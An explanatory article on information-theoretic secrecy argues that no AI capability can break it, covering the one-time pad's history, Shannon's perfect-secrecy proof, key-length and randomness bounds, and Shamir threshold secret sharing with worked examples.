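# Information-theoretic secrecy as a limit no AI capability can overcome

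## Keys, ciphers and adversaries with unlimited computing power

A method of hiding information has information-theoretic secrecy if an eavesdropper who intercepts the hidden form learns nothing about the content, however much computing power they have. The best-known example is the one-time pad, a cipher that telegraph engineers and army cryptographers worked out around 1918 and that the mathematician Claude Shannon proved secure in the 1940s. Another is threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret among several holders so that any group smaller than a set number has no information about it.

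Nearly all the encryption in everyday use lacks information-theoretic secrecy. Websites, banks and messaging apps rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and AI models have begun to find faster attacks on some ciphers of this kind, as Metz reported in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (New York Times, 2026). A guarantee that holds against unlimited computing power should be immune to such attacks, which is the basis for the claim that no AI capability can overcome information-theoretic secrecy.

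### Plaintext, ciphertext and key

A cipher uses a secret value, called the key, to turn a message (the plaintext) into an unreadable form (the ciphertext). Anyone who has the key can reverse the process. The sender and receiver agree on the key beforehand, and can then send the ciphertext over open channels such as radio or the internet, where an adversary may record it.

Many ciphers combine the key with the message by XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. With a four-bit message:

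| | |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | 1011 |
| Key | 0110 |
| Ciphertext | 1101 |

Encrypting the message 1011 with the key 0110 gives 1101. The key has a 1 in its second and third places, so those two bits of the message flip. Applying the same key to 1101 flips them back and restores 1011. For letters, the sender numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25, adds the key letter's number to the message letter's, and subtracts 26 if the sum is more than 25. The receiver subtracts the key instead of adding it.

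The one-time pad XORs the message with a key that is as long as the message, uniformly random (every string of that length is equally likely), and never used for another message.

Only the key in this description is secret. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even after the enemy learns how it works. Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), calling it "pessimistic and hence safe" and adding that one must expect the enemy to discover the method eventually. The assumption matters particularly for AI adversaries, because a model with access to every cryptography textbook and the source code of the program it is attacking has no information beyond what the theory already allows the enemy.

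### Two kinds of security

*Information Theoretic Cryptography* (Maurer, 1999) distinguishes computational security, where breaking a system is possible but infeasible, from information-theoretic security, where breaking it is impossible even with infinite computing power. Computational security depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that some problem has no fast solution. Maurer noted that nobody had proved any computational problem hard for a reasonable model of computation, and there is still no such proof for the problems today's ciphers rely on. Daniele Micciancio, a computer scientist, told Metz that one can potentially solve these problems, "but not without taking a very long amount of time".

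How long it takes to search for a key depends on the attacker. According to lecture notes from the US Naval Academy, a single processor that does nothing but count upwards would need more than 200 million years to reach 2<sup>80</sup>. A million such processors would need about 200 years. These figures assume that the attacker has to try the keys one by one, but attackers usually break a cipher by finding a method that avoids most of that work.

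A cipher that uses a short key on a long message shows what an attacker with unlimited time can learn. The Caesar cipher moves every letter of the message the same number of places along the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys. Shannon opened a book at random, took the text starting "creases to", and calculated the probability an enemy would assign to each possible reading after intercepting one letter of the ciphertext, then two, and so on. The enemy starts with prior probabilities, based on the ordinary frequencies of letters in English, and uses the ciphertext to update them to posterior probabilities. The correct reading had a probability of 2.8% after one letter, 3.8% after two, 11% after three and 37% after four. At four letters a wrong reading was still more likely, at 63%. At five letters the correct reading had a probability of 100%, because the other 25 keys all gave nonsense.

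A larger set of keys delays this moment but doesn't prevent it. In a simple substitution cipher each letter of the alphabet has its own substitute, which makes about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys, over 300 times the number in the counting example. Shannon estimated that only one sensible reading survives after about 30 letters. He divided the number of decimal digits in the count of keys by the redundancy of English, the degree to which its spelling and grammar constrain each letter, which he estimated at 0.7 digits per letter. He took the count of keys to have about 20 digits, but it has about 27, as Diffie (2015) noted in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, and the corrected answer is nearer 38 letters. For a modern cipher with a 256-bit key, which has some 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, the same rule gives roughly 110 letters. An ordinary email is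 longer than that, so its ciphertext determines its contents, and only the computation needed to work them out protects it.

If each letter of a five-letter message gets its own random shift, instead of the single shift used in a Caesar cipher, there are 26<sup>5</sup>, or 11,881,376, possible keys. An attacker who tries them all will produce the original message, but also every other five-letter string, each exactly once. The results will include both HOUSE and RIVER, and nothing in the ciphertext favours one over the other. This cipher is the letter version of the one-time pad, and *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of the textbook Joy of Cryptography, includes an exercise on the flaw in the try-every-key attack. The attack assumes that the attacker can recognise the right key, which is possible only when wrong keys give nonsense.

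The difference between the two kinds of security depends more on whether the key is short relative to the message than on whether the cipher is weak or strong. Shannon remarked that even the Caesar cipher hides a single letter perfectly, because its key is long enough for one letter. He defined perfect secrecy as the condition in which seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any possible message, and he proved that it requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

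### The unbounded adversary

A proof of secrecy has to define the attacker. Information-theoretic proofs use an unbounded adversary, which can apply any function to what it receives, with no limit on computation. Joy of Cryptography gives a concrete version, in which the adversary is an arbitrary program that can call one small routine. The program chooses a message and passes it to the routine, which draws a fresh random key, XORs it with the message and returns only the ciphertext. Letting the adversary choose the message covers the worst case, since outsiders in practice often influence what people encrypt.

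An adversary with unlimited computing power can stand in for any future AI system. An AI model's output depends on its inputs and perhaps on some random choices. Even if the model has discovered new mathematics or uses a quantum computer, it is still computing some function of what it received, and the proof covers all functions. The argument therefore needs no forecast of how capable AI will become, unlike computational security, where a claim such as "this would take a trillion years" assumes that nobody will find a much faster method.

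Perfect secrecy ensures that intercepting an encrypted message doesn't improve an adversary's guess about its contents, but that guess may already be good. An AI model that knows a company well might be 90% sure, before intercepting anything, that the company will accept an offer. With perfect secrecy, the model is still 90% sure after intercepting the encrypted answer. Better models may make better guesses from public information, and no cipher prevents that.

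An unbounded adversary has unlimited computing power but sees only what it receives. Joy of Cryptography lists several assumptions behind the one-time pad's security proof: the attacker learns nothing about the key by other means, cannot influence how the victim generates it, and cannot observe how long encryption takes or how much electricity the processor uses. Cryptographers call leaks through timing or power use side channels. An attacker with access to one may succeed with far less computing power than the unbounded adversary because it has information that the unbounded adversary lacks.

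### From Miller's shift-numbers to Shannon's proof

The one-time pad predates the theory that explains it. In 1882 Frank Miller, a banker in Sacramento, published a codebook for telegrams that turned phrases into code words and five-digit numbers. Bellovin (2011), in *Frank Miller*, found in it the first description of a one-time pad. Miller told bankers to draw up a list of irregular "shift-numbers", such as 483, 281 and 175, and add one to each code number. The correspondent in New York would hold a copy of the list. Each shift-number was to be erased after use because, as Miller correctly argued, any system that lets the same cipher word appear twice with the same meaning is open to detection. But he offered no method for generating the numbers, and the scheme had no convenient way to show where in the list a message began, so telegrams arriving out of order would cause trouble. Bellovin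 doubted that anyone had ever used it. Documents that came to light later suggest otherwise, and *Further Information on Miller's 1882 One-Time Pad* (2016) concluded that the scheme was used more than had been supposed.

The version that entered general use came from the American telephone company AT&T. Its engineer Gilbert Vernam built a machine that XORed each character typed on a teleprinter with a character from a paper tape, and applied for a patent in September 1918. Joseph Mauborgne, an officer in the US Army Signal Corps, worked with the company on the project. The traditional account, from the historian David Kahn, credits Vernam with the random key and Mauborgne with the rule against reusing it. Bellovin (2014), in *Vernam, Mauborgne, and Friedman*, went back to the archives and largely reversed this, concluding that Vernam most likely thought of the non-repeating tape and that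 Mauborgne may have suggested randomness to him. The evidence is patchy, and much of it is letters the people involved wrote decades later.

A true one-time tape was awkwardly large. Bellovin estimates that a reel of 100,000 characters, the bare minimum for a day's traffic, would have been about 0.6 metres across, and a reel of a million over two metres. So Lyman Morehouse, an AT&T engineer, joined two short tapes into loops, one of 1,000 characters and one of 999, and XORed them to make a key that doesn't repeat for 999,000 characters. In June 1918 AT&T sent seven test messages to Riverbank Laboratories, a private research centre where the cryptanalyst William Friedman worked. One used a true one-time tape, three used the same stretch of tape in whole or in part, and three used the loops. The company expected Friedman to solve the messages with the reused tape, but considered the loops as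 secure as the true one-time tape. In August the army's Military Intelligence office called the 999,000-letter key "absolutely indecipherable", provided that no two messages started at the same point.

Friedman broke the loops. They produced 999,000 characters of key from only 1,999 random ones, so the machine was in effect applying a short key to a long message. Bellovin concluded that Friedman grasped the advantage of the true one-time tape, but that neither Mauborgne nor anyone at AT&T really did. Vernam's patent described the key characters as "preferably selected at random" but also allowed a predetermined series of letters or words, which would have removed the guarantee of secrecy.

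Shannon supplied the missing theory at Bell Telephone Laboratories in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (1945), a confidential memorandum dated 1 September 1945. (His 1949 paper gives the date as 1946.) The memorandum separates "theoretical secrecy", which concerns whether an enemy with unlimited time could solve a system at all, from "practical secrecy", which concerns how to make a solvable system laborious to solve. These are now called information-theoretic and computational security. Diffie found that the memorandum contained all the content of the 1949 paper and much of Shannon's 1948 paper on communication. He concluded that Shannon had developed information theory for cryptography, contrary to the usual assumption that information theory came first.

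### What the claim leaves open

Popular accounts state the conclusion without qualification. The programming tutorial Invent with Python, for example, calls the one-time pad impossible to crack no matter how powerful the computer or how clever the hacker. This is true if the attacker has only the ciphertext. Whether it limits what AI can do depends on what the secrecy protects and how often real systems meet the conditions for it.

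The protection covers only the content of a message. Shannon set aside systems that conceal a message's existence, and an eavesdropper on a one-time pad can still see who is writing to whom, when, and how long the messages are. The basic proof also assumes an adversary who only listens, so it does not cover one who alters the ciphertext in transit. Most importantly, the guarantee concerns only information, and an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a company account, can do a great deal without reading any particular secret.

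The people who use the cipher have to meet its conditions by producing truly random keys, getting them to the other party safely, and destroying them after one use. Shannon thought the amount of key required was the main drawback for anyone with a large correspondence. He saw a place for perfect secrecy in letters between the highest levels of command, and in cases where very few messages are possible, such as a yes or no.

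## The proof that a one-time pad hides its message from any adversary

Shannon stated perfect secrecy as a condition on the adversary's prior and posterior probabilities. Write M for the message, K for the key and C for the ciphertext. The prior for a message m is P(M = m), and the posterior after seeing a ciphertext c is P(M = m | C = c), where the bar means "given that". A cipher has perfect secrecy if

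P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m)

for every message, every ciphertext that can occur and every set of prior probabilities. The sender rarely knows what the adversary already believes, so the guarantee has to hold for all priors, including very lopsided ones.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into a condition that is easier to check:

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m) × P(C = c | M = m) / P(C = c)

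The posterior equals the prior if the last two terms cancel, which happens when the ciphertext c is as likely under message m as it is overall. So a cipher has perfect secrecy if, for each ciphertext, the probability of getting it is the same whichever message the sender encrypts. This condition doesn't involve the priors, so anyone who knows how the cipher works can check it. In the university lecture notes *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Reyzin treats the two conditions as separate definitions and proves each from the other.

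### The proof

In a one-time pad, the message and the key are both n bits long. For any message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c, namely m XOR c. The key is uniformly random, so that one key has probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. Hence P(C = c | M = m) = 2<sup>−n</sup>. This probability doesn't depend on m, so the pad has perfect secrecy.

The proof holds only if every possible key is equally likely. The key must be as long as the message, because there would be too few shorter keys to turn each message into every possible ciphertext. It must also be independent of the message, so the sender cannot, for example, derive it from the text.

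The proof is simple enough for a computer to verify in full. *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) contains a machine-checked version that pairs keys instead of counting them. For any two messages m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub>, it pairs each key k with the key k XOR m<sub>0</sub> XOR m<sub>1</sub>. Encrypting m<sub>0</sub> with k gives the same ciphertext as encrypting m<sub>1</sub> with k's partner. All keys are equally likely, so every ciphertext has the same probability under both messages.

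A one-time pad's random key can come out as all zeros, in which case the ciphertext is the message itself. Discarding such a key and drawing another would make the cipher slightly worse, because an eavesdropper who knew the rule could rule out the intercepted string as the message. As long as the all-zero key stays in the pool, the fact that a ciphertext happens to read as plain English is no evidence that it is the message.

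The one-time pad uses XOR for its speed, and other operations can replace it. Shannon showed that a cipher with equal numbers of messages, keys and ciphertexts has perfect secrecy exactly when all keys are equally likely and exactly one key encrypts each message to each ciphertext. In a table of ciphertexts with a row for each message and a column for each key, each ciphertext then appears once in every row and column. Such a table is called a Latin square. Any Latin square gives a perfectly secret cipher when the keys are equally likely, including the one for the letter-by-letter addition in the previous section.

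### A worked example

Suppose an adversary has watched an army for weeks and is 90% sure that its next order will be "attack" rather than "retreat". The sender writes "attack" as 1 and "retreat" as 0, and XORs the bit with one random key bit. The adversary intercepts a 1. If the order was "attack", the key bit must have been 0, and if it was "retreat", the key bit must have been 1. Each key value has probability 0.5.

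| Order | Prior | Probability of ciphertext 1 | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 |
| retreat | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 |

Intercepting a 0 gives the same posteriors. The adversary is still 90% sure.

Now suppose the key generator is faulty and produces 0 with probability 0.6. A ciphertext of 1 then has probability 0.6 under "attack" and 0.4 under "retreat", and the posterior for "attack" rises from 90% to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%. A ciphertext of 0 lowers it from 90% to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%. The adversary's best guess is "attack" in both cases, but the leak can still matter, because an adversary deciding whether to move its reserves might do so at 93% and not at 86%. Shannon justified his definition on the grounds that a change in the probabilities can change what the enemy does.

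### Why cleverness does not help

The proof makes no assumption about how the adversary computes, and the data-processing inequality shows why it doesn't need one. The inequality uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a message, H(M), is the average uncertainty about it in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits for the 90/10 order. The mutual information, I(M; C), is the average amount by which seeing C reduces that uncertainty. Perfect secrecy is equivalent to I(M; C) = 0.

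Let G be whatever the adversary produces from the ciphertext, for example a guess at the message, a ranking of candidates or a decision to attack. G depends on C and perhaps on some random choices of the adversary's own. The inequality is

I(M; G) ≤ I(M; C)

so no processing of the ciphertext can yield more information about the message than the ciphertext had to begin with. To prove it, add up the information that C and G together carry about M, in either order:

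I(M; C, G) = I(M; C) + I(M; G | C) = I(M; G) + I(M; C | G)

The term I(M; G | C) is the extra information about the message that G gives to somebody who already has C. It is zero because G comes entirely from C and from random choices independent of the message. The term I(M; C | G) cannot be negative. Therefore I(M; G) ≤ I(M; C). For the one-time pad I(M; C) is zero, so I(M; G) is zero too, for every possible G.

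The inequality also holds for ordinary ciphers, but it does not protect them. Their ciphertexts already determine any long message, so a better algorithm can help a great deal by extracting that information. A one-time pad's ciphertext contains no information about the message, so a better algorithm does not help.

The same point can be made without information theory. Dodis, in *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited*, measured security by comparing the real ciphertext with a random value independent of the message. For the pad, n coin tosses can serve as the random value. An adversary with any method for attacking one-time pads could feed it n coin tosses in place of the ciphertext and be right exactly as often. If an AI model names the correct order 90% of the time after reading the intercepted traffic, it would also do so 90% of the time after reading the coin tosses, because its accuracy comes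 entirely from what it knew about the message beforehand.

Adversaries usually have other information as well, such as earlier messages, news reports or a spy's account of a meeting. The adversary's prior takes all of this into account, and seeing the ciphertext does not change it. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) gives a textbook-style treatment in which the adversary knows the full encryption method and even the probability with which the sender chooses each message. The proof no longer applies if the adversary has information about the key. If the adversary has a photograph of half a key sheet, for example, the remaining uncertainty about the key is too small to hide the whole message.

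### Why the key must be as long as the message

The one-time pad needs a key as long as everything it encrypts, and Shannon proved that no cipher with perfect secrecy can avoid this burden. Decrypting one ciphertext with every key in turn gives at most one message per key. If there are fewer keys than messages, some message is not among the results. Its probability was above zero before the adversary saw the ciphertext and is zero afterward, so the cipher does not have perfect secrecy.

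Suppose a sender encrypts a two-bit message, which can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, using only three possible keys, 00, 01 and 10. An adversary intercepts 11. Decrypting it with the three keys gives 11, 10 and 01, so the message cannot be 00. If all four messages were equally likely before the interception, the probability of each remaining message has risen from 25% to 33%.

Counting keys can flatter a cipher whose keys are not equally likely. The entropy form of the bound corrects for this:

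H(K) ≥ H(M)

The uncertainty in the key must be at least as great as the uncertainty in the message. Dodis derives it by splitting the uncertainty about the message into three parts:

H(M) = H(M | K, C) + I(M; C) + I(M; K | C)

H(M | K, C) is the uncertainty the receiver still has about the message after decrypting, which is zero. I(M; C) is also zero if the cipher has perfect secrecy. The remaining term, I(M; K | C), is how much someone with the ciphertext would learn about the message if given the key, and it can't exceed H(K).

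For example, a sender might take a key thousands of letters long from a published book. If the adversary has the book, and the only secret is which of a million starting positions the sender chose, then H(K) is about 20 bits. The key can then hide only about 20 bits of message, which is a handful of words at best.

The bound also allows a shorter key for English text, which has less entropy than its length in letters would allow. Shannon pointed out that the sender can first compress the message to remove the redundancy and then apply the pad to the shorter result. He estimated that redundancy takes up about 0.7 of the 1.4 decimal digits that a random letter could carry, so compression would roughly halve the key. *Universal Encryption of Individual Sequences Under Maximal Leakage* (2025) proves a modern version for a single given text, with no assumptions about how likely different texts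 are. It uses Lempel-Ziv compression, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. The key used per symbol can't be much smaller than the compressed length per symbol minus the leakage the sender will tolerate, and for long texts, compressing and then applying a one-time pad comes as close to this limit as possible. However, the compressed length depends on the content, so an eavesdropper who sees that a long report has shrunk to almost nothing can tell that it was repetitive.

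### Attempts to manage with less key

A cipher that fell short of perfect secrecy by one part in a billion would satisfy most people, but accepting such a tiny leak does not allow a much shorter key. Cryptographers had long believed this, but Dodis could find no clean written proof and so supplied one.

Give the adversary a message and a ciphertext, and let it judge whether they belong together. Its advantage, ε, is the difference between how often it answers yes for a genuine pair and how often it does so when the ciphertext has no connection with the message. Perfect secrecy means that ε is 0 for every adversary, and an ε of 1 means that some adversary can always tell. Dodis considers an adversary that decrypts the ciphertext with every key and answers yes if the message turns up. For a genuine pair it always turns up. For an unrelated pair, with all messages equally likely, the chance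 is at most the number of keys divided by the number of messages. The gap between the two is at least 1 − |K|/|M|, where the bars denote the number of possible keys and messages. If the designer promises that no adversary has an advantage above ε, then

|K| ≥ (1 − ε) × |M|

Allowing the adversary some advantage barely shortens the key. Whatever the length of the message, an advantage of 1% saves about 0.015 bits, and an advantage of 50% saves one bit. Even an advantage of 99.9%, which leaves practically no security, saves only 10 bits. Allowing the receiver to fail to decrypt occasionally gives an equally small saving, because the failure rate adds to the advantage ε.

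The other possible concession is to limit the adversary's computing power while still demanding an advantage of exactly zero. This doesn't help either, since even a very weak adversary can try a single key and may be lucky. Dodis, Fuller and Golovnev (2013), in *Optimality of One-time MACs and Shannon Impossibility*, use an adversary that only decrypts with the most likely key. If keys are shorter than messages, this gives it a tiny advantage over guessing the message directly. A short-key cipher must therefore assume that the adversary's computing power is limited and also accept that the adversary might succeed by luck, as everyday encryption does.

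People still claim to have got around the bound, and assessing such a claim requires knowing what kind of security it refers to. *New Ideas on a New Old Type of Cipher* (2026) examines a one-time pad in which each position of the message has its own secret number base. The sender adds a pad digit to the message digit at each position and takes the remainder on dividing by the base. The paper proves that keeping the bases secret can't replace any part of the pad. Perfect secrecy still requires the pad digit at each position to take every value below the base with equal probability, whether or not the adversary knows the bases. Suppose the pad at a base-10 position never took the value 9. An adversary who knew the base and saw a ciphertext digit of 3 could then rule out 4 as the message digit. Hidden bases might lengthen the adversary's search, but that is computational security, and the paper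 leaves open whether the gain would be significant.

Some physical schemes have a better claim to avoid the theorem's bound, because they change the situation it describes. *Comparison of security mechanisms* (2026) gives the bound H(M | C) ≤ H(K) for ciphers in which the message and key completely determine what both the receiver and the eavesdropper get. It means that the adversary's remaining uncertainty about the message can't exceed the uncertainty in the key. If noise on the line reaches the eavesdropper but not the receiver, the two no longer hold the same ciphertext, and the bound does not apply. Quantum stream ciphers, which hide the signal in the unavoidable noise of light, try to exploit this. Their security depends on a physical claim about how good a copy the eavesdropper can get. Adding random choices to an ordinary cipher does not avoid the bound, because Dodis's proof covers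 randomised encryption in which both sides see the same ciphertext.

Some ciphers with short keys also hold against unbounded adversaries, but only for messages that the adversary finds very hard to predict. Their guarantee would not cover the 90/10 order to attack or retreat.

### Why a key works only once

The definition of perfect secrecy concerns one message under one key, and it gives no assurance about a second. Suppose the sender encrypts m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> with the same key. XORing the two ciphertexts makes the key cancel out:

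(m<sub>1</sub> XOR k) XOR (m<sub>2</sub> XOR k) = m<sub>1</sub> XOR m<sub>2</sub>

In the earlier example, encrypting 1011 with the key 0110 gave 1101. Encrypting a second message, 1001, with the same key gives 1111. An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 0010, and so learns that the messages agree everywhere except in the third place. An eavesdropper who also knew either message could work out the other.

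The counting argument explains why reusing a key is fatal for ordinary text. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> possible pairs of n-bit messages but only 2<sup>n</sup> keys, so at most 2<sup>n</sup> pairs are consistent with the two ciphertexts. Each guess at the first message fixes the second. An analyst who suspects that one message contains the word "division" can try it at each position and see whether readable text appears in the other. Shannon estimated how much ciphertext determines a message by dividing the size of the key by the redundancy of the language. A random key for N letters has about 1.4N decimal digits, and dividing by a redundancy of 0.7 digits per letter gives 2N letters, the length of two messages. By this estimate, the reading becomes unique at about the second use of a key, and a third use puts it beyond doubt. Analysts have read real one-time-pad traffic by exploiting reused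 keys.

No other way of combining key and message would allow unlimited reuse of the key. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) includes a general lemma that a key of finite length can hide only a finite number of messages from an unbounded adversary. A sender with a million bits of key can send many messages, but each must use key bits that no earlier message has used.

If the key is fresh every time, learning old messages doesn't help an adversary read any others. The adversary can XOR an old message with its ciphertext to recover the key used for it, but that key is independent of the key used for any other message.

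### What imperfect randomness costs

Most physical devices that generate random bits have a slight bias. Suppose each key bit is 1 with probability 0.51, independently of the others, and each message bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Shannon's formula for the adversary's remaining uncertainty about the message is H(M | C) = H(M) + H(C | M) − H(C). H(M) and H(C) are both 1 bit, and H(C | M) is the entropy of a key bit, which is 0.99971 bits. So each ciphertext bit leaks about 0.0003 bits of information about the message.

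| Probability that a key bit is 1 | Information leaked per million message bits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.51 | about 290 bits |
| 0.55 | about 7,200 bits |
| 0.60 | about 29,000 bits |
| 0.75 | about 189,000 bits |

While the bias is small, the leak grows with its square, so a generator that is ten times closer to fair leaks about a hundredth as much. If each key bit is 1 with probability 0.51, the leak is nearly negligible for a million unpredictable message bits, because the adversary can guess each one with 51% accuracy instead of 50%. Repetitive messages are more exposed. If a sensor transmits the same status bit 10,000 times, with a new key bit each time, the ciphertext bits will lean towards one value, and an adversary who guesses that most of the key bits were 1s will recover the status bit about 98% of the time.

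A fixed bias is easy to remove. John von Neumann suggested taking the bits in pairs, turning 01 into 0 and 10 into 1, and discarding 00 and 11. The two mixed pairs are equally likely whatever the bias is, so the output is perfectly fair, though only about a quarter as long as the input. But this method requires the bits to be independent and the bias to stay the same. A real device may drift as it warms up, or produce bits that depend on earlier ones in ways that nobody has measured. Theorists therefore study sources with weaker guarantees, for instance that the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, whatever the earlier bits were. For such sources, no fixed procedure can guarantee even a single bit that is closer to fair than the source's own bits, however many of them it combines.

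That result left open whether such a source could still supply the key for some cipher other than the pad. McInnes and Pinkas (1991), in *On the Impossibility of Private Key Cryptography with Weakly Random Keys*, proved that it can't, even for a one-bit message. Their main case is a source of n-bit keys with a limit on how likely any one key can be. If the limit is one bit short of full randomness, so that a key can have up to twice its fair probability, then for any cipher, some source within the limit lets an eavesdropper guess the message correctly at least 75% of the time. If it is two bits short, so that a key can have up to four times its fair probability, the eavesdropper can be right every time, however long the key is.

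The proof is another counting argument. An eavesdropper's strategy labels every possible ciphertext 0 or 1 as a guess at the message. For each key only two ciphertexts can occur, one for each message, so a quarter of all possible labellings get both right. By averaging over the keys, we find that some labelling must be right on both messages for at least a quarter of the keys. A source two bits short of full randomness may draw all its keys from that quarter, and the eavesdropper is then always right. A source one bit short must spread its keys over at least half of the possible ones. It can use that quarter plus another quarter for which the eavesdropper is right half the time, for an average of 75%.

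This argument uses a worst-case source, chosen with knowledge of the cipher. A physical source such as a noisy diode is not chosen to defeat the cipher. The theorem shows that knowing how much entropy a generator produces, without knowing more about how its output departs from uniform randomness, is not enough to prove a cipher secure. It does not imply that anyone can read messages encrypted with a slightly imperfect generator.

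Dodis, Ong and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness*, extended this to adversaries with limited computing power and to sources with an extremely small bias in each bit. They showed that if two functions of the key look alike for every source of this type, they give the same output on almost every key. A cipher whose encryptions of 0 and 1 looked alike would therefore produce the same ciphertext for both, and the receiver could not decrypt it. The same reasoning rules out secret sharing with such sources. Digital signatures remain possible, under a strong hardness assumption, because a forger has to predict an entire signature, and entropy alone makes that difficult. Secrecy is harder to achieve because any detectable difference between two encryptions counts as a failure.

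Some sources are useless for making fair bits yet good enough for encryption, but only for very short messages. A key that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 hides one bit perfectly if the sender adds the two and takes the remainder on division by 3, although no function of that key is a fair coin. Bosley and Dodis show in *Does Privacy Require True Randomness?* that if a source of n-bit keys can securely encrypt a message of b bits, where b is larger than the base-2 logarithm of n, then one can extract nearly b almost perfectly random bits from the key. For a key of about a million bits, the logarithm is 20, so if a cipher can securely hide a 1,000-bit message with such a key, the key yields about 960 bits that are within roughly one part in a million of perfectly random.

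Their construction encrypts a fixed message with the key, then applies a suitable fixed function to the ciphertext. Because the cipher is secure, the encryption of the fixed message is statistically close to the encryption of a random one. For each key, a random b-bit message leads to 2<sup>b</sup> equally likely ciphertexts, and Bosley and Dodis show that some single function spreads all of these sets almost evenly over its outputs. The extracted bits could therefore serve as a one-time pad. So unless the key is exponentially longer than the message, any cipher that is secure against unbounded adversaries can be used to produce a one-time pad, and a better cipher cannot make up for a poor source of randomness.

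Two independent weak sources, however, are enough to make nearly perfect random bits, although Dodis and Ong question the assumption of independence when both sources belong to one party. McInnes and Pinkas gave another method, in which the two parties share a weak secret key and the sender also has truly random bits that need not be secret. To hide one message bit, the sender draws a random string X as long as the key, multiplies X and the key together bit by bit, and XORs the results into a single bit, which serves as the pad. The sender transmits X openly alongside the ciphertext, and the receiver, who has the key, repeats the calculation to recover the pad. An eavesdropper who knows X but is sufficiently uncertain about the key can do little better than guess.

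### What perfect secrecy leaves exposed

A one-time pad leaves the adversary with any prior beliefs about the message and also reveals its length, because the proof compares only messages of the same length. "Attack" has six letters and "retreat" has seven, so if the sender encrypted the order letter by letter, an eavesdropper who knew it was one of those two words could identify it by counting, even if the pad was used flawlessly. The sender can prevent this by filling every message up to a fixed length and encrypting the filler too, but this uses more key and requires choosing a maximum length in advance. Shannon noted that when the number of possible messages is infinite, no finite key gives perfect secrecy.

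He also addressed the objection that any intercepted ciphertext reveals that somebody sent a message. In a footnote, he proposed adding a "blank" to the possible messages and encrypting and sending it whenever there was nothing to say. The eavesdropper then sees the same traffic on quiet days as on busy ones. A link that carried 1,000 bits a second this way would use nearly 11 megabytes of key a day, even if nobody sent a real message.

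## The proof that secret shares reveal nothing below a threshold

A one-time pad requires its owner to protect a key instead of a message. If the owner keeps only one copy of the key, a fire or a failed disk can destroy it, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) calls the danger of loss the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats punched cards.

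Threshold secret sharing protects a secret against both loss and theft. A dealer splits the secret into n shares and gives one to each of n holders. Any k holders can recover the secret, but any k − 1 have no information about it. George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently published such schemes in 1979. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) recommended setting n to 2k − 1. With five holders and a threshold of three, for example, the secret can still be recovered after any two shares are lost, and thieves who take two of the remaining three learn nothing about it.

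### Splitting a secret with XOR

The simplest scheme has two holders, who must combine their shares to recover the secret. The dealer draws a random string as long as the secret, gives it to one holder, and gives the other the XOR of the string and the secret. If the secret is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the shares are 0110 and 1101, the same numbers as in the first one-time-pad example. The scheme is a one-time pad in which one person holds the key and the other holds the ciphertext. The proof in the previous section shows that the holder of 1101 learns nothing about the secret. The holder of 0110 also learns nothing, because the dealer drew that string independently of the secret.

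To split a secret among n holders, the dealer gives a random string to each of the first n − 1 holders and gives the last holder the XOR of all those strings with the secret. Any n − 1 holders together have no information about the secret. If one holder loses a share, the secret is gone, so the method protects against theft but increases the risk of accidental loss.

### Shamir's polynomial

Shamir began with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 ordinary locks, one for each possible group of five, because every such group must lack the key to at least one lock. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

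Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of locks. It takes two points to determine a straight line, so for a threshold of two, the dealer picks a random line whose value at x = 0 is the secret and gives each holder one other point on it. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

Take the prime 17 and the secret 11. The dealer draws a slope at random from 0 to 16 and gets 5, so the line is f(x) = 11 + 5x. The three shares are

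f(1) = 16

f(2) = 21, which leaves 4

f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. From x = 1 to x = 2 the line changes by 4 − 16 = −12, which equals 5 modulo 17, so its value at x = 0 is 16 − 5 = 11. They can also compute it directly as 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 32 − 4 = 28, which equals 11 modulo 17. Holders 2 and 3 can compute 3 × f(2) − 2 × f(3) = 12 − 18 = −6, which also equals 11 modulo 17.

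Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. For every possible secret there is one slope that fits:

| Possible secret | Slope that fits | What the other two shares would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 15 and 14 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 and 8 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 and 9 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 and 16 |

The other thirteen secrets work in the same way. The dealer was equally likely to draw each of the 17 slopes, so the share 16 gives holder 1 no reason to prefer any secret over another.

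The dealer must be allowed to draw a slope of 0, even though it gives every holder the secret itself as a share. If a cautious programmer made the dealer draw again, holder 1, whose share is 16, could rule out 16 as the secret. The one-time pad must allow the all-zero key for the same reason.

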